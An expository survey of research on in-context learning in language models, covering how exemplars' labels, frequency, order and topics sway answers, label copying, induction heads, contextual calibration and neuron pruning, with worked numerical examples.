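An exemplar can help a model in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the exemplars show the model which task the user means, and the model applies what it already knew. In task learning, the model picks up a new link between inputs and labels from the prompt. Sorting reviews into "positive" and "negative" requires only recognition, while the shop's "tier A" and "tier B" would require learning.

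Altering the labels can separate recognition from learning. If the labels are drawn at random from the real label space, the exemplars contain no consistent rule, and only recognition can help. If abstract labels (numbers or letters) consistently replace the real ones, the model can't rely on the labels' ordinary meaning and has to learn the rule. In the 2023 experiments, recognition did not improve with model size or more exemplars, whereas learning improved with both. With the largest model and more than 16 exemplars, abstract labels gave better results than random ones.

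Task recognition and task learning also seem to depend on different parts of the model. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found a separate set of attention heads for each. The recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the task's labels in general, and the learning heads turn it towards the correct label.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models follow the exemplars or their prior knowledge by flipping the labels, labeling every positive review in the prompt "negative" and vice versa. Each prompt held 16 exemplars per class. The study scored answers against the true labels, so a model that is 80% accurate with correct exemplars would drop to 20% if it adopted the flipped rule perfectly and stay at 80% if it ignored the exemplars.

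When all labels were flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the datasets fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of the smaller models in each family changed much less and seldom fell below 50%. Model size also mattered when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones very little, and on two datasets only the larger models did better than guessing. They concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger.

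Size is not the only possible explanation, though. The accuracy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fell to chance but no lower, and the paper counts it as a small model because it behaved like one. That makes the claim about size partly circular. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which also differed from GPT-3 in its training.

Google's PaLM models allowed a cleaner test of instruction tuning because each size came in both a base version and a tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Tuning made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", with the 8-billion-parameter model gaining 9.6 points. But it also made them rely more on the ordinary meaning of words. When all the labels in the prompt were flipped, the base models' accuracy, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%, while the tuned models never fell clearly below guessing. This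 may be specific to how Google tuned them, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed the flipped labels.

### What later work disputes

All these models are now several generations old, and later studies have contested both main results. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, surveyed research on the data in prompts and listed the importance of correct labels as an open question. The studies they cite find that how much correct labels matter depends on the task and its difficulty, the experimental setup and the size of the model. The survey also lists work in which small models do override their prior knowledge. The useful number of exemplars is also disputed, with some studies finding no further gain after four or eight and others finding gains up to 32.

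Newer experiments make a strict size threshold look unlikely. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned flipped labels from exemplars, including some with just over a billion parameters. Gao and Gao (2026) found in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* that base models with three to four billion parameters learn the labels "foo" and "bar" from a dozen exemplars.

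Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues the opposite after testing eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The paper's main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate is always zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures are more informative. With eight flipped exemplars, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. The model followed the exemplars on about half the queries, so it neither ignored them nor fully adopted their rule.

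Labels mattered even more in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, where Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The prompt contained a definition of each category and 20 similar exemplars. When they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the exemplars but not in the definitions, F1 (weighted by class size) fell from 0.77 to 0.46 for Mistral 7B and from 0.81 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B. F1 fell much less on a set of party manifestos with 49 categories, where the two swapped labels cover a smaller share of the texts.

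That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore the rule in the exemplars. The categories may explain the difference. Almost any model can tell praise from complaint, but the line between an assassination and an act of terrorism depends on the conventions of one dataset, so the model has to learn it from the prompt. Consistent relabelling also influences models much more than random labels, which contradict each other. In the same study, randomly chosen exemplars with correct labels lowered the score in all 12 comparisons. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that such exemplars add little once the prompt explains the labels.

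### An example with odds

A simple calculation shows how the same exemplars can be useless to one model, valuable to another and harmful to a third. The odds for a label are its probability divided by the probability of the other label, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that each exemplar multiplies the odds for the correct label by a factor r:

odds after k exemplars = prior odds × rᵏ

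The prior odds are the odds the model would assign with no exemplars in the prompt. The value of r is 1.5 for a helpful exemplar and 1/1.5 for a misleading one. The query is the review of the broken hinge, and the table shows the probability of "negative", the correct label.

| No exemplars | Four helpful | Four misleading | Eight misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (19 to 1) | 99% | 79% | 43% |
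| 80% (4 to 1) | 95% | 44% | 14% |
| 50% (1 to 1) | 84% | 16% | 4% |

Four helpful exemplars multiply the odds by about five in every row. That adds 34 points to the probability for the undecided model but only four for the confident one. Their gains in accuracy differ even more. If a model always gives the more probable label, the confident model answers "negative" with or without the exemplars, so its accuracy on this query does not change. Accuracy rises only on queries where the exemplars move the probability of the correct label from below one half to above it, and a model that is already good at the task has few such queries.

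Misleading exemplars lead a model away from the correct answer by the same process. The model that began at 80% switches to a wrong answer after four of them, and the model that began at 95% switches after eight. A stronger prior raises the number of misleading exemplars needed to change a model's answer, but enough of them will still change it.

Krishna Kumar's results for Llama 3.1 8B show the pattern in real data. Eight correct exemplars raised the model's score on film reviews by 2.1 points, from 90.4%, and its accuracy at identifying duplicate questions from 40.6% to 78.4%. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) likewise reports that proprietary models, which it assumes have stronger priors, gained less from exemplars than open models did.

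A weak prior leaves room for improvement but does not guarantee it. On hate speech, the same Llama model began at 66.4% and gained only 0.4 points, and on another set of paraphrases, correct exemplars lowered its accuracy from 69.2% to 64.6%. On the duplicate questions, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 71.6% even with every label flipped. Most of the gain on that task cannot have come from the rule, because the flipped exemplars showed the wrong one.

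Gao and Gao found that with a dozen exemplars and arbitrary labels, the typical odds that Qwen3-4B gave the correct label were roughly 6 to 1. When the labels described the classes, such as "animal" and "food", the odds rose to about 220 to 1. The exemplar texts were the same, so the difference came from what the model had already learned about the label words.

The constant factor r is a simplification, because a tenth exemplar usually repeats much of what the first nine have shown. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from N exemplars, measured as the logarithm of the odds, as proportional to N raised to a power below one. If the power were one half, 16 exemplars would carry four times the evidence of one. The probability still follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

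### The number of labels and the number of errors

In the example above, each exemplar is simply helpful or misleading. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically what makes it so in a task with two labels. Their results rest on strong assumptions:

- Each text is a point in space, and the texts of a class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a centre.
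- The centres differ from task to task. In pretraining, they lie around two opposite points, which represent the model's prior knowledge.
- Pretraining labels contain no errors, and every proportion of positive labels is equally likely.
- Exemplars are independent draws, and the model combines them with its prior knowledge exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

With n₊ positive and n₋ negative exemplars, the odds for "positive" are then

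odds = (n₊ + 1) / (n₋ + 1) × L(x)

where L(x) measures how much better the query x fits the positive cloud than the negative one. The fraction in front depends only on how often each label appears. Four exemplars of each class give a fraction of 1, which has no effect. Six positive and two negative ones give 7/3. If the query's own text favours "negative" by 2 to 1, the odds become 7/6 in favour of "positive", and the model gets the query wrong although every exemplar is correct. Even one exemplar doubles the odds for its own label before the model has considered the text, which is a reason for caution about the single-exemplar prompts in the peer-review and software tests.

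The exemplars also change L(x), because the model estimates the centre of each cloud from its prior knowledge and from the exemplars together. After n exemplars of a class, the prior keeps a weight of

σ² / (σ² + nσ_M²)

where σ² is the variance of texts within a class and σ_M² the variance of the centres across pretraining tasks. If the two are equal, four exemplars reduce the weight of the prior to one fifth. He and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial data of this kind and gave it tasks that reversed what it had learned. It did badly with one exemplar, but reached about 87% accuracy with 20.

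Wrong labels pull the estimated centres towards each other. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of positive and negative exemplars that have the correct label. As long as p₊ + p₋ is greater than one, fewer labelling errors in a class mean higher accuracy on that class. If the sum is exactly one, the labels contain no information about the rule, and with enough exemplars the model can do no better than guess.

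Random labels in a two-label task meet that last condition, yet Min and colleagues found only small drops in performance. The theory describes what happens as the number of exemplars grows without limit and the prior stops affecting the prediction, and 16 exemplars may be far too few for that. The theoretical model also treats every label in the prompt as correct because its pretraining data contained no wrong ones, and a model trained on web text has less basis for doing so.

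He and colleagues tested two real base models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, on film reviews, usually with 50 exemplars. As the share of positive exemplars grew, both models became more accurate on positive reviews and less accurate on negative ones. Accuracy on a class also rose when more of its exemplars were labeled correctly, as the theory predicts.

A model can also learn to favour the less frequent label. In another simulation, the team trained a small transformer on prompts in which exactly half the labels were positive. When all the exemplars in a new prompt had positive labels, it answered "negative", which brought the labels closer to balance. Language models do not train on such strictly balanced prompts, and the two real models moved towards the more frequent label.

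## Copying an exemplar's label or answer

The drift of Pythia and Llama 2 towards the more frequent label is one form of label copying, in which a model repeats a label because it appears in the prompt. A match between the answer and an exemplar's label does not prove copying, because in a task with two labels almost every answer matches some exemplar. A model can also make proper use of a similar exemplar. If the prompt contains a review of another broken hinge, labelled "negative", that label is good evidence about the new review, so copying and proper use give the same answer.

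### One query, two labels for its nearest exemplar

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the labels "great" and "terrible". The query is a product review: "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." Two prompts contain the same three exemplars but differ in one label.

| Exemplar | Label in the first prompt | Label in the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
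| Gives a software company zero stars | great (wrong) | great (wrong) |
| Advises against buying the player at any price | great (wrong) | terrible (right) |
| Has no complaints about the player so far | terrible (wrong) | terrible (wrong) |
| The model's answer to the query | great | terrible |

The second exemplar is the closest to the query, and changing its label changes the model's answer. Someone who saw only the second prompt would think the model had judged the review correctly. But the change also switches the majority label from "great" to "terrible", so this one case cannot show whether the model followed the nearest exemplar or the more common label.

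Lyu's team also tested the base model GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews. When they picked exemplars at random, replacing correct labels with random ones made little difference, as Min and colleagues had found. Random labels hurt performance much more when the exemplars were the ones most similar to the query. The team then put the query itself among the exemplars, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model gave that label.

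| Label attached to the copy of the query | GPT-J gives that label | GPT-NeoX gives that label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row is weak evidence of copying, since GPT-J got 84% of these reviews right with ordinary exemplars. The second row is much stronger evidence, because GPT-J gave the wrong label 74% of the time, compared with about 16% expected if the copy had no effect.

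Whether copying the label is a mistake depends on the task. If the labels were a shop's own "tier A" and "tier B", repeating the label of an identical text would be the best answer. With "great" and "terrible", the exemplar contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words, and the model mostly followed it anyway.

This copying can make a model less accurate with exemplars than without them. To build exemplars without labelled data, Lyu and colleagues retrieved sentences similar to the query and gave them random labels. On one set of reviews, this lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 73.2% zero-shot to 62.1%. They then replaced each retrieved sentence with its neighbour in the source text, which is usually on the same subject but less similar to the query. They also changed the labels to synonyms such as "good" and "bad", so the prompt no longer contained the exact words the model had to choose between.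 Accuracy rose to 80.1%, although the labels were still random. These scores come from channel scoring. With the more usual direct scoring, GPT-J started at chance, so even the first set of exemplars helped, but the two changes added another 14 points.

*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines the copy rate as the share of answers that equal the most recent exemplar's label. This rate needs a baseline, because even a perfect classifier would have a copy rate of about 50% on a balanced task with two labels and randomly ordered exemplars. The study therefore combines the copy rate with a test in which it shuffles the exemplars' labels. If the copy rate is high and shuffling barely changes accuracy, the model is probably responding more to a label's position than to the text beside it.

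### Frequent labels and recent ones

A model may also copy labels from exemplars that do not resemble the query. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 and found that the answers were biased towards labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. In one test, they gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four film reviews, three labelled positive followed by one labelled negative. The model answered "negative" for nearly 90% of a test set in which half the reviews were positive.

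In another prompt, reversing the order of two exemplars lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%, even though the texts and labels stayed the same. On factual questions with no fixed set of labels, half of the model's answers repeated one of the four exemplar answers, though a repeat was correct for only a quarter of the questions.

Zhao and colleagues treated this bias as a constant lean that they could measure and remove. They kept the exemplars but replaced the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". Any preference that the model then shows must come from the rest of the prompt or from the model itself. Their correction, called contextual calibration, is

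q = softmax(W p), with W = diag(p₀)⁻¹

where p contains the label probabilities for the real query and p₀ those for the empty one. In plain terms, the method divides each label's probability by the probability that the label gets from "N/A". The softmax function only rescales the results, so the label with the highest ratio wins.

For a prompt with one negative exemplar followed by one positive one, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a real review a 58% probability:

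positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

The correction changes the answer from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, it is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

A biased model can still distinguish the classes. With another prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but the probability was higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. Labelling reviews positive only above a threshold of 68% would have produced 94% accuracy. Calibration finds a suitable threshold without labelled data. With eight exemplars, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 82%.

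### Consistently wrong labels, and a recent case

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested what happens when every exemplar has the wrong label. They permuted the labels so that, for example, all sports stories were labelled "business" and all business stories "science". They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. With 40 exemplars, GPT-J's accuracy across 14 classification datasets was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half the labels permuted.

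To test whether the labels had merely confused GPT-J, the team counted how often it chose the label that the permutation assigned to the query's class, using the nine datasets with more than two labels. After 40 exemplars it did so about twice as often as at the start, so many of its errors followed the exemplars. This is not clear proof of copying, because the model could have learned the consistent permutation as a rule, like the flipped labels in the experiments of Wei and colleagues.

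There is less evidence about recent models. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 190 questions about simulated measurements from physics experiments. Most prompts contain three solved cases and a new set of data, and the answers are numbers. In preliminary tests, models sometimes repeated an exemplar's answer instead of working out the new one. Wong and colleagues therefore made sure that no correct answer matched an exemplar's answer in the same prompt, so a copied number could not be exactly right. They do not report how often models copied answers or which models did so. Designers of classification tests can rarely do this, because the correct label is usually among the exemplars' labels.

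### How an earlier label reaches the answer

The best-known mechanism for copying is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe as a pair of attention heads working together. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later, the pair makes B more likely to come next. In the prompt about the hinge, it works as follows:

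1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each token. The word "negative" now carries a trace of the colon before it.
2. At the final colon, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to tokens that carry this trace, which are the exemplars' labels.
3. The second head raises the logits of those labels, so the model becomes more likely to output one of them.

Every exemplar in that prompt has the same "Sentiment:" before its label, so a literal match does not help the model choose between "negative" and "positive". Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also have a looser version of the mechanism, which matches contexts that are similar but not identical. Such a head could favour the label of the review most similar to the query.

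Their evidence is strongest for small models made only of attention layers, where disabling these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, it is mostly correlational. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is quite different from classification. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds causal evidence from two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. On pattern-matching tasks, blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads reduced performance about as much as disabling those heads completely.

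To find heads that carry wrong labels, Halawi and colleagues first estimated what GPT-J would answer at each layer by applying the model's final output step to its intermediate states. Accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels until around layer 14, after which correct labels raised it and permuted labels lowered it. Skipping everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with permuted labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Evidently, some information favouring the true label was present halfway through the model, and later layers overrode it.

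The team then scored each head by how much more attention it gave to the labels of exemplars in the query's own class than to the labels of other exemplars. They disabled the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. This closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted exemplars and barely affected accuracy with correct ones. Disabling five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the heads on a toy task with labels such as "animal" and "sport", so the same heads must carry labels in many kinds of task. When only half the labels were wrong, however, disabling the five heads closed just 15% of the gap.

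### Repetition that feeds itself

Another account starts from language models' tendency to get stuck repeating a sentence. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each repetition makes another more likely. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, linked this effect to exemplars. When they repeated "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA 7B, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

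Repetition can make one token raise the probability of another even when the words around them change. The team kept two tokens of a sentence fixed, replaced the rest at random and repeated the pattern. Within a few repetitions, the probability of the second token rose from near zero to about 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if they were apart. An exemplar's label directly follows a marker such as "Answer:", so the stronger, adjacent case applies. This effect is narrower than contextual entrainment, which raises the probability of any token that has already appeared in the prompt.

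Yan and colleagues then used multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In some exemplars, they moved the correct answer to option D by swapping the option texts, so every exemplar remained correct. The table shows accuracy in percent on a test set in which each letter was correct equally often. The last column is the average calculated from the other two.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Questions with answer D | Questions with answer A, B or C | All questions |
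|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Five, with answers balanced across the letters | 59.5 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Five, all with answer D | 77.2 | 58.1 | 62.8 |

With five exemplars whose answer was D, the model did much better when D was correct and worse when it was not. These changes almost cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the model's strong bias toward D.

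Repetition can also help. Seeing "Answer:" repeatedly followed by one of the four letters makes the model reply with a letter instead of a remark about the question. In a separate test on LLaMA 65B, replacing the exemplars' questions and option texts with random tokens did not weaken this effect, but changing the option letters or the "Answer:" marker did. The same process can thus teach a model which labels to choose from and bias it towards one of them.

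### Encoding, merging and copying

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, combined several of these ideas in one account, which they tested on Llama 3 and Falcon models with four exemplars per prompt. It has three steps:

1. Encoding: the token just before each label, usually a colon, collects a summary of the text before it. The colon after the query does the same.
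2. Merging: each exemplar's label takes in the summary from its colon, so the label token now represents both the text and the label.
3. Copying: at the query's colon, attention heads find label tokens whose summaries resemble the query's, and copy the label information from them.

In the second step, the heads associate a text with whatever label follows it. Their attention was almost the same for correct and incorrect labels. The model can therefore copy the label of an exemplar that resembles the query even when that label is wrong, which fits the results of Lyu and colleagues. On this account, copying a label and using an exemplar properly rely on the same mechanism.

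The account could also explain why models favour frequent labels. More than half of the heads that copied labels did not concentrate on the correct ones. Suppose a prompt has three positive exemplars and one negative exemplar that closely resembles the query. One head puts 70% of its attention on the negative exemplar and 10% on each of the others, while two more heads spread their attention evenly. If the three heads count equally, the positive exemplars together receive 60% of the attention, which favours the positive label.

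| Heads | Attention on "negative" | Attention on "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| One selective head | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Each of two unselective heads | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average of all three | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the three heads count equally, their combined output favours "positive", even though the selective head picked out the right exemplar. Real heads differ in strength, so this is only an illustration. Cho and colleagues attribute the lean towards recent labels to the first step. Summaries of texts that are close together in the prompt are more alike, so the last exemplars look more similar to the query than they are.

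The team tested the circuit by cutting connections in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6% with all of them in place. Cutting the connections from the exemplars' labels to the query's colon lowered the score by about ten points, while cutting the same number of other connections barely lowered it. Cutting the merging step lowered it by only 3.4 points. The circuit seems to be real, but removing the exemplars entirely lowered the score by almost 18 points, so they must also help in other ways.

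### Removing "copying" neurons

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026) tried to remove copying from the model itself. They looked for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that shift probability from the correct answer to an exemplar's answer. They searched using a task in which the model counts the vowels in a word. A prompt might show that "Dolphin" has two and "Beautiful" has five, then ask about "Octopus", which has three. The correct count never appeared among the exemplars' answers, so a model that copied was always wrong.

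For each neuron, the team increased its weight from zero to its normal value in 20 small steps. At each step, they measured how sensitive the gap between the two probabilities was to that weight:

Δ = P(exemplar's answer) − P(correct answer)

score = (w / 20) × the sum of ∂|Δ|/∂w over the 20 steps

where w is the neuron's normal weight. This method is called Integrated Gradients. The researchers averaged the scores over 300 prompts and set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of the neurons in each part of the model, and kept whichever choice did best on 100 further vowel-counting prompts. They used the resulting model on all other tasks without further adjustment.

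The models came from the GPT-2, BLOOM, OPT, Llama and Mamba families and had at most 8 billion parameters. Pruning helped most when the models were small and there were few exemplars. With two exemplars, it raised the smallest GPT-2 model's accuracy at naming the next letter of the alphabet from 17% to 55%, and its accuracy at giving the opposite of a word from 10% to 29%. Removing the same number of random neurons did not produce comparable gains.

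Pruning helped much less on text classification. For film reviews, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 87.3% to 89.8% with two exemplars, but only from 92.0% to 92.2% with four. Simply using one positive and one negative exemplar gave 88.1%. Pruning also raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 12%. The increase was less than 2% for the other models.

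Ali and colleagues count a wrong answer as a copy if it matches an exemplar's answer. This works for vowel counts but not for a task with two labels, where every readable wrong answer counts as a copy once both labels are in the prompt. Even for vowel counts, some matches are accidental. The words had between one and eight vowels, so if wrong answers were spread evenly over that range, one exemplar would match 14% of them and four exemplars with different answers would match 57%.

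With one exemplar, 75% to 99% of the errors were copies in eight of the nine models, far more than chance would produce. With four exemplars, the share was 68% to 91%, closer to the chance level. Pruning Llama 3 8B lowered the share of copies among its errors on an object-counting task from 24% to 15%, so most of its errors on that task were not copies even before pruning.

### Whether some models copy more than others

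Model family explains little of the difference in these vowel-counting results. With four exemplars, copies made up 68% to 87% of the errors in the four OPT models, 69% and 91% in the two BLOOM models, and 79% in Llama 3 8B. The rates vary as much within a family as between families, and each comes from a single run. Instruction tuning made no clear difference either, as pruning improved a base OPT model and its instruction-tuned counterpart by similar amounts.

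The parts of a model that carry wrong labels seem to differ between models. When Halawi and colleagues disabled all the attention heads in the later layers, accuracy with permuted labels rose by ten points in GPT-J and by four in the largest GPT-2 model, but did not rise in GPT-NeoX. A remedy that works on one model may therefore not help another that copies just as much.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby exemplar gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest favoured the combined answer. The models in this last group were also more accurate. Further training on artificial documents moved models towards combining information, so this difference between models can come from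 their training data. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained only on prompts with similar exemplars copied more blindly than models also trained on contrasting ones.

The GPT-3 results of Zhao and colleagues show the clearest link between bias and the benefit of exemplars. Going from no exemplars to one lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four of six classification datasets, but raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all six. Zhao and colleagues attribute such losses to the smaller model's tendency to repeat the exemplar's label. The table shows mean accuracy across the six datasets, in percent, before and after calibration.

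| Model | Zero-shot | Eight exemplars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 2.7B | 43.1 | 50.0 | +6.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | 45.5 | 71.4 | +25.9 |
| GPT-3 2.7B, calibrated | 51.9 | 63.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, calibrated | 62.1 | 77.3 | +15.2 |

Before calibration, the large model gains 19 points more from exemplars than the small one, but calibration reduces the difference to less than four points. Biases towards particular labels therefore account for most of the difference in gain between these two models. Copying is responsible for only part of it, because calibration also removes biases that have nothing to do with exemplars, and most of the reduction comes from a rise in the large model's zero-shot score. Calibration raises the small model's score by almost 14 points with exemplars and about nine without them, so the exemplars probably added some bias.

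These two models differ in size and belong to the same family, so the table cannot explain differences between families.

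## When an exemplar's topic or wording appears in the output

An exemplar contains a text and a label, and the text's content can also affect the answer. In the prompt below, a model has to name the topic of a medical text after two exemplars about trade.

```
Name the main topic of each text.

Text: The two countries agreed to cut tariffs on steel and cars.
Topic: international trade

Text: Coffee exports fell after the new customs rules took effect.
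Topic: trade regulation

Text: The new tablet lowered blood pressure in patients with kidney disease.
Topic:
```

A good answer would be "treatment of high blood pressure". Topic leakage could spoil this answer in several ways. If the prompt allows only the labels "health" and "trade", the subject of the exemplars may sway the model towards "trade". If the model words the label itself or explains its choice, it may use terms from the exemplars, as in "trade in blood pressure tablets". If the task is free writing, such as a summary of the text, the exemplars' theme may lead the model to focus on the market for the tablet rather than on the patients.

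The bare answer "trade" is ambiguous, because the word also appears in both exemplars' labels and the model may simply have copied it. Label copying can be very strong in such prompts. When every exemplar had the same valid label, Liu found accuracy of 12% or less in six small models. An experimenter can separate the two causes by changing the exemplars' texts while keeping their labels, or the reverse. Measuring leakage also requires a baseline, since an output about a tablet may mention sales for good reasons:

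leakage = share of outputs with trade terms after trade exemplars − share after exemplars on another subject

If 9% of the outputs mention trade after trade exemplars and 4% do so after exemplars about sport, the leakage is five percentage points.

Clear published cases of a model assigning one text's topic to another are hard to find, and some of the evidence is anecdotal. The best evidence from classification concerns the choice between fixed labels. Most of the other evidence comes from prompts that contain a stray word, sentence or instruction instead of exemplars.

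### The same labels with different texts

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave the base model GPT-J four news exemplars and changed their texts while keeping the labels "world", "technology", "business" and "sports" in that order. In one set, all four texts had something to do with business. The "world" exemplar reported an investment conference in Vietnam, and the "sports" exemplar reported a racing driver's contract. In another set, the texts leaned towards sport, with American gymnasts under "world" and Manchester United's television revenue under "business".

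The query was an article about video games, and the correct label was "technology". GPT-J answered "world" with no exemplars, "business" when the exemplars were business texts, and "sports" when they were sports texts.

The team then added two more sets of exemplars and used a test set with 25 articles per label. The table shows the average probability that GPT-J gave each label. An unbiased model should average about 0.25 for each.

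| Subject of the exemplars' texts | "Business" | "Sports" | "World" | "Technology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | **0.34** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Sport | 0.28 | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| World news | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.26** | 0.21 |
| Technology | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 | **0.28** |

With each set, the label that matched the exemplars' subject had the highest average probability, five to nine points above the same label's average with the other three sets. The frequency and order of the labels cannot explain this, because both were the same throughout. GPT-J also does not seem to have been learning from the labels. An exemplar that labels an investment conference "world" should teach a model that business content alone does not make a story "business", yet GPT-J became more likely to answer "business".

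This is the clearest evidence that an exemplar's subject can sway a label, but Jang and colleagues tried only one set of four exemplars per subject on one model with six billion parameters, so the size of the shift may depend on those texts. They also report average probabilities here, not how many articles received a different label.

They call the effect the demonstration shortcut, meaning that the model relies on what the exemplars' texts already mean to it instead of on how the exemplars pair texts with labels. To correct it, they adapted the calibration method of Zhao and colleagues, which measures a model's lean by replacing the query with "N/A". In the new version, each exemplar's text takes a turn as the query while the other exemplars stay in the prompt. The model classifies it once with its words in order and once with them shuffled. For K exemplars, the estimated lean towards label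 y is

b(y) = (1/K) × the sum over exemplars i of [λ P(y | text i) + (1 − λ) P(y | shuffled text i)]

and the corrected score is

score(y) = P(y | query) / b(y)

where λ sets the balance between the two versions and is normally 0.5. Suppose GPT-J gives the video game article a probability of 0.36 for "business" and 0.30 for "technology", but averages 0.40 and 0.20 on the exemplars' own texts. The corrected scores are 0.9 and 1.5, so the answer changes to "technology".

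Across 27 classification datasets, with eight exemplars per prompt, this correction raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60. Using "N/A" in place of the shuffled texts gave only 0.49. The exemplars' own words therefore seem better than an empty query for estimating the model's bias. However, the method also removes biases unrelated to subject matter, so the gain does not measure topic leakage.

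### Words that become likelier once they are in the prompt

*Text Generation with Exemplar-based Adaptive Decoding* (2019) reports an early case of leaked wording in a summarising model trained to follow the style of a similar exemplar. When the developers changed the place name in one exemplar from Britain to Canada, the model's summary put a train collision from southern Europe in North America. This is a single handmade example, and it does not involve a modern prompted model.

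A possible mechanism in prompted models is contextual entrainment, in which any token that has already appeared in the prompt becomes more probable, whether or not it is relevant. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identified it by putting a short context before a question and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those for the question alone. They used four kinds of context. The examples in the table all come before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside, and the correct answer is "orange".

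| Kind of context | Example | Token to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Related: another fact of the same kind | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant: a fact of a different kind | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random: one token drawn at random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual: a false fact of the same kind | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

In all five models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B), a token became more probable when it appeared in the context, even if it was a random word. These tokens typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. A hundredfold increase raises a probability of 0.0001 to only 0.01, so a large relative increase may not change the answer.

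Meaning also affects the output, since false facts raised the probability of their tokens more than true ones did. A related context can help when a question is unclear. Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football" as continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of", but favoured "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first. Irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the correct token's logit in every model except the instruction-tuned one.

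Unlike induction heads, entrainment does not need a repeated prefix. In the prompt about the tablet, induction heads could make the model repeat "international trade", because "Topic:" comes before both that phrase and the blank. Entrainment could also make "tariffs" and "coffee" more likely, although the words just before them do not reappear before the blank.

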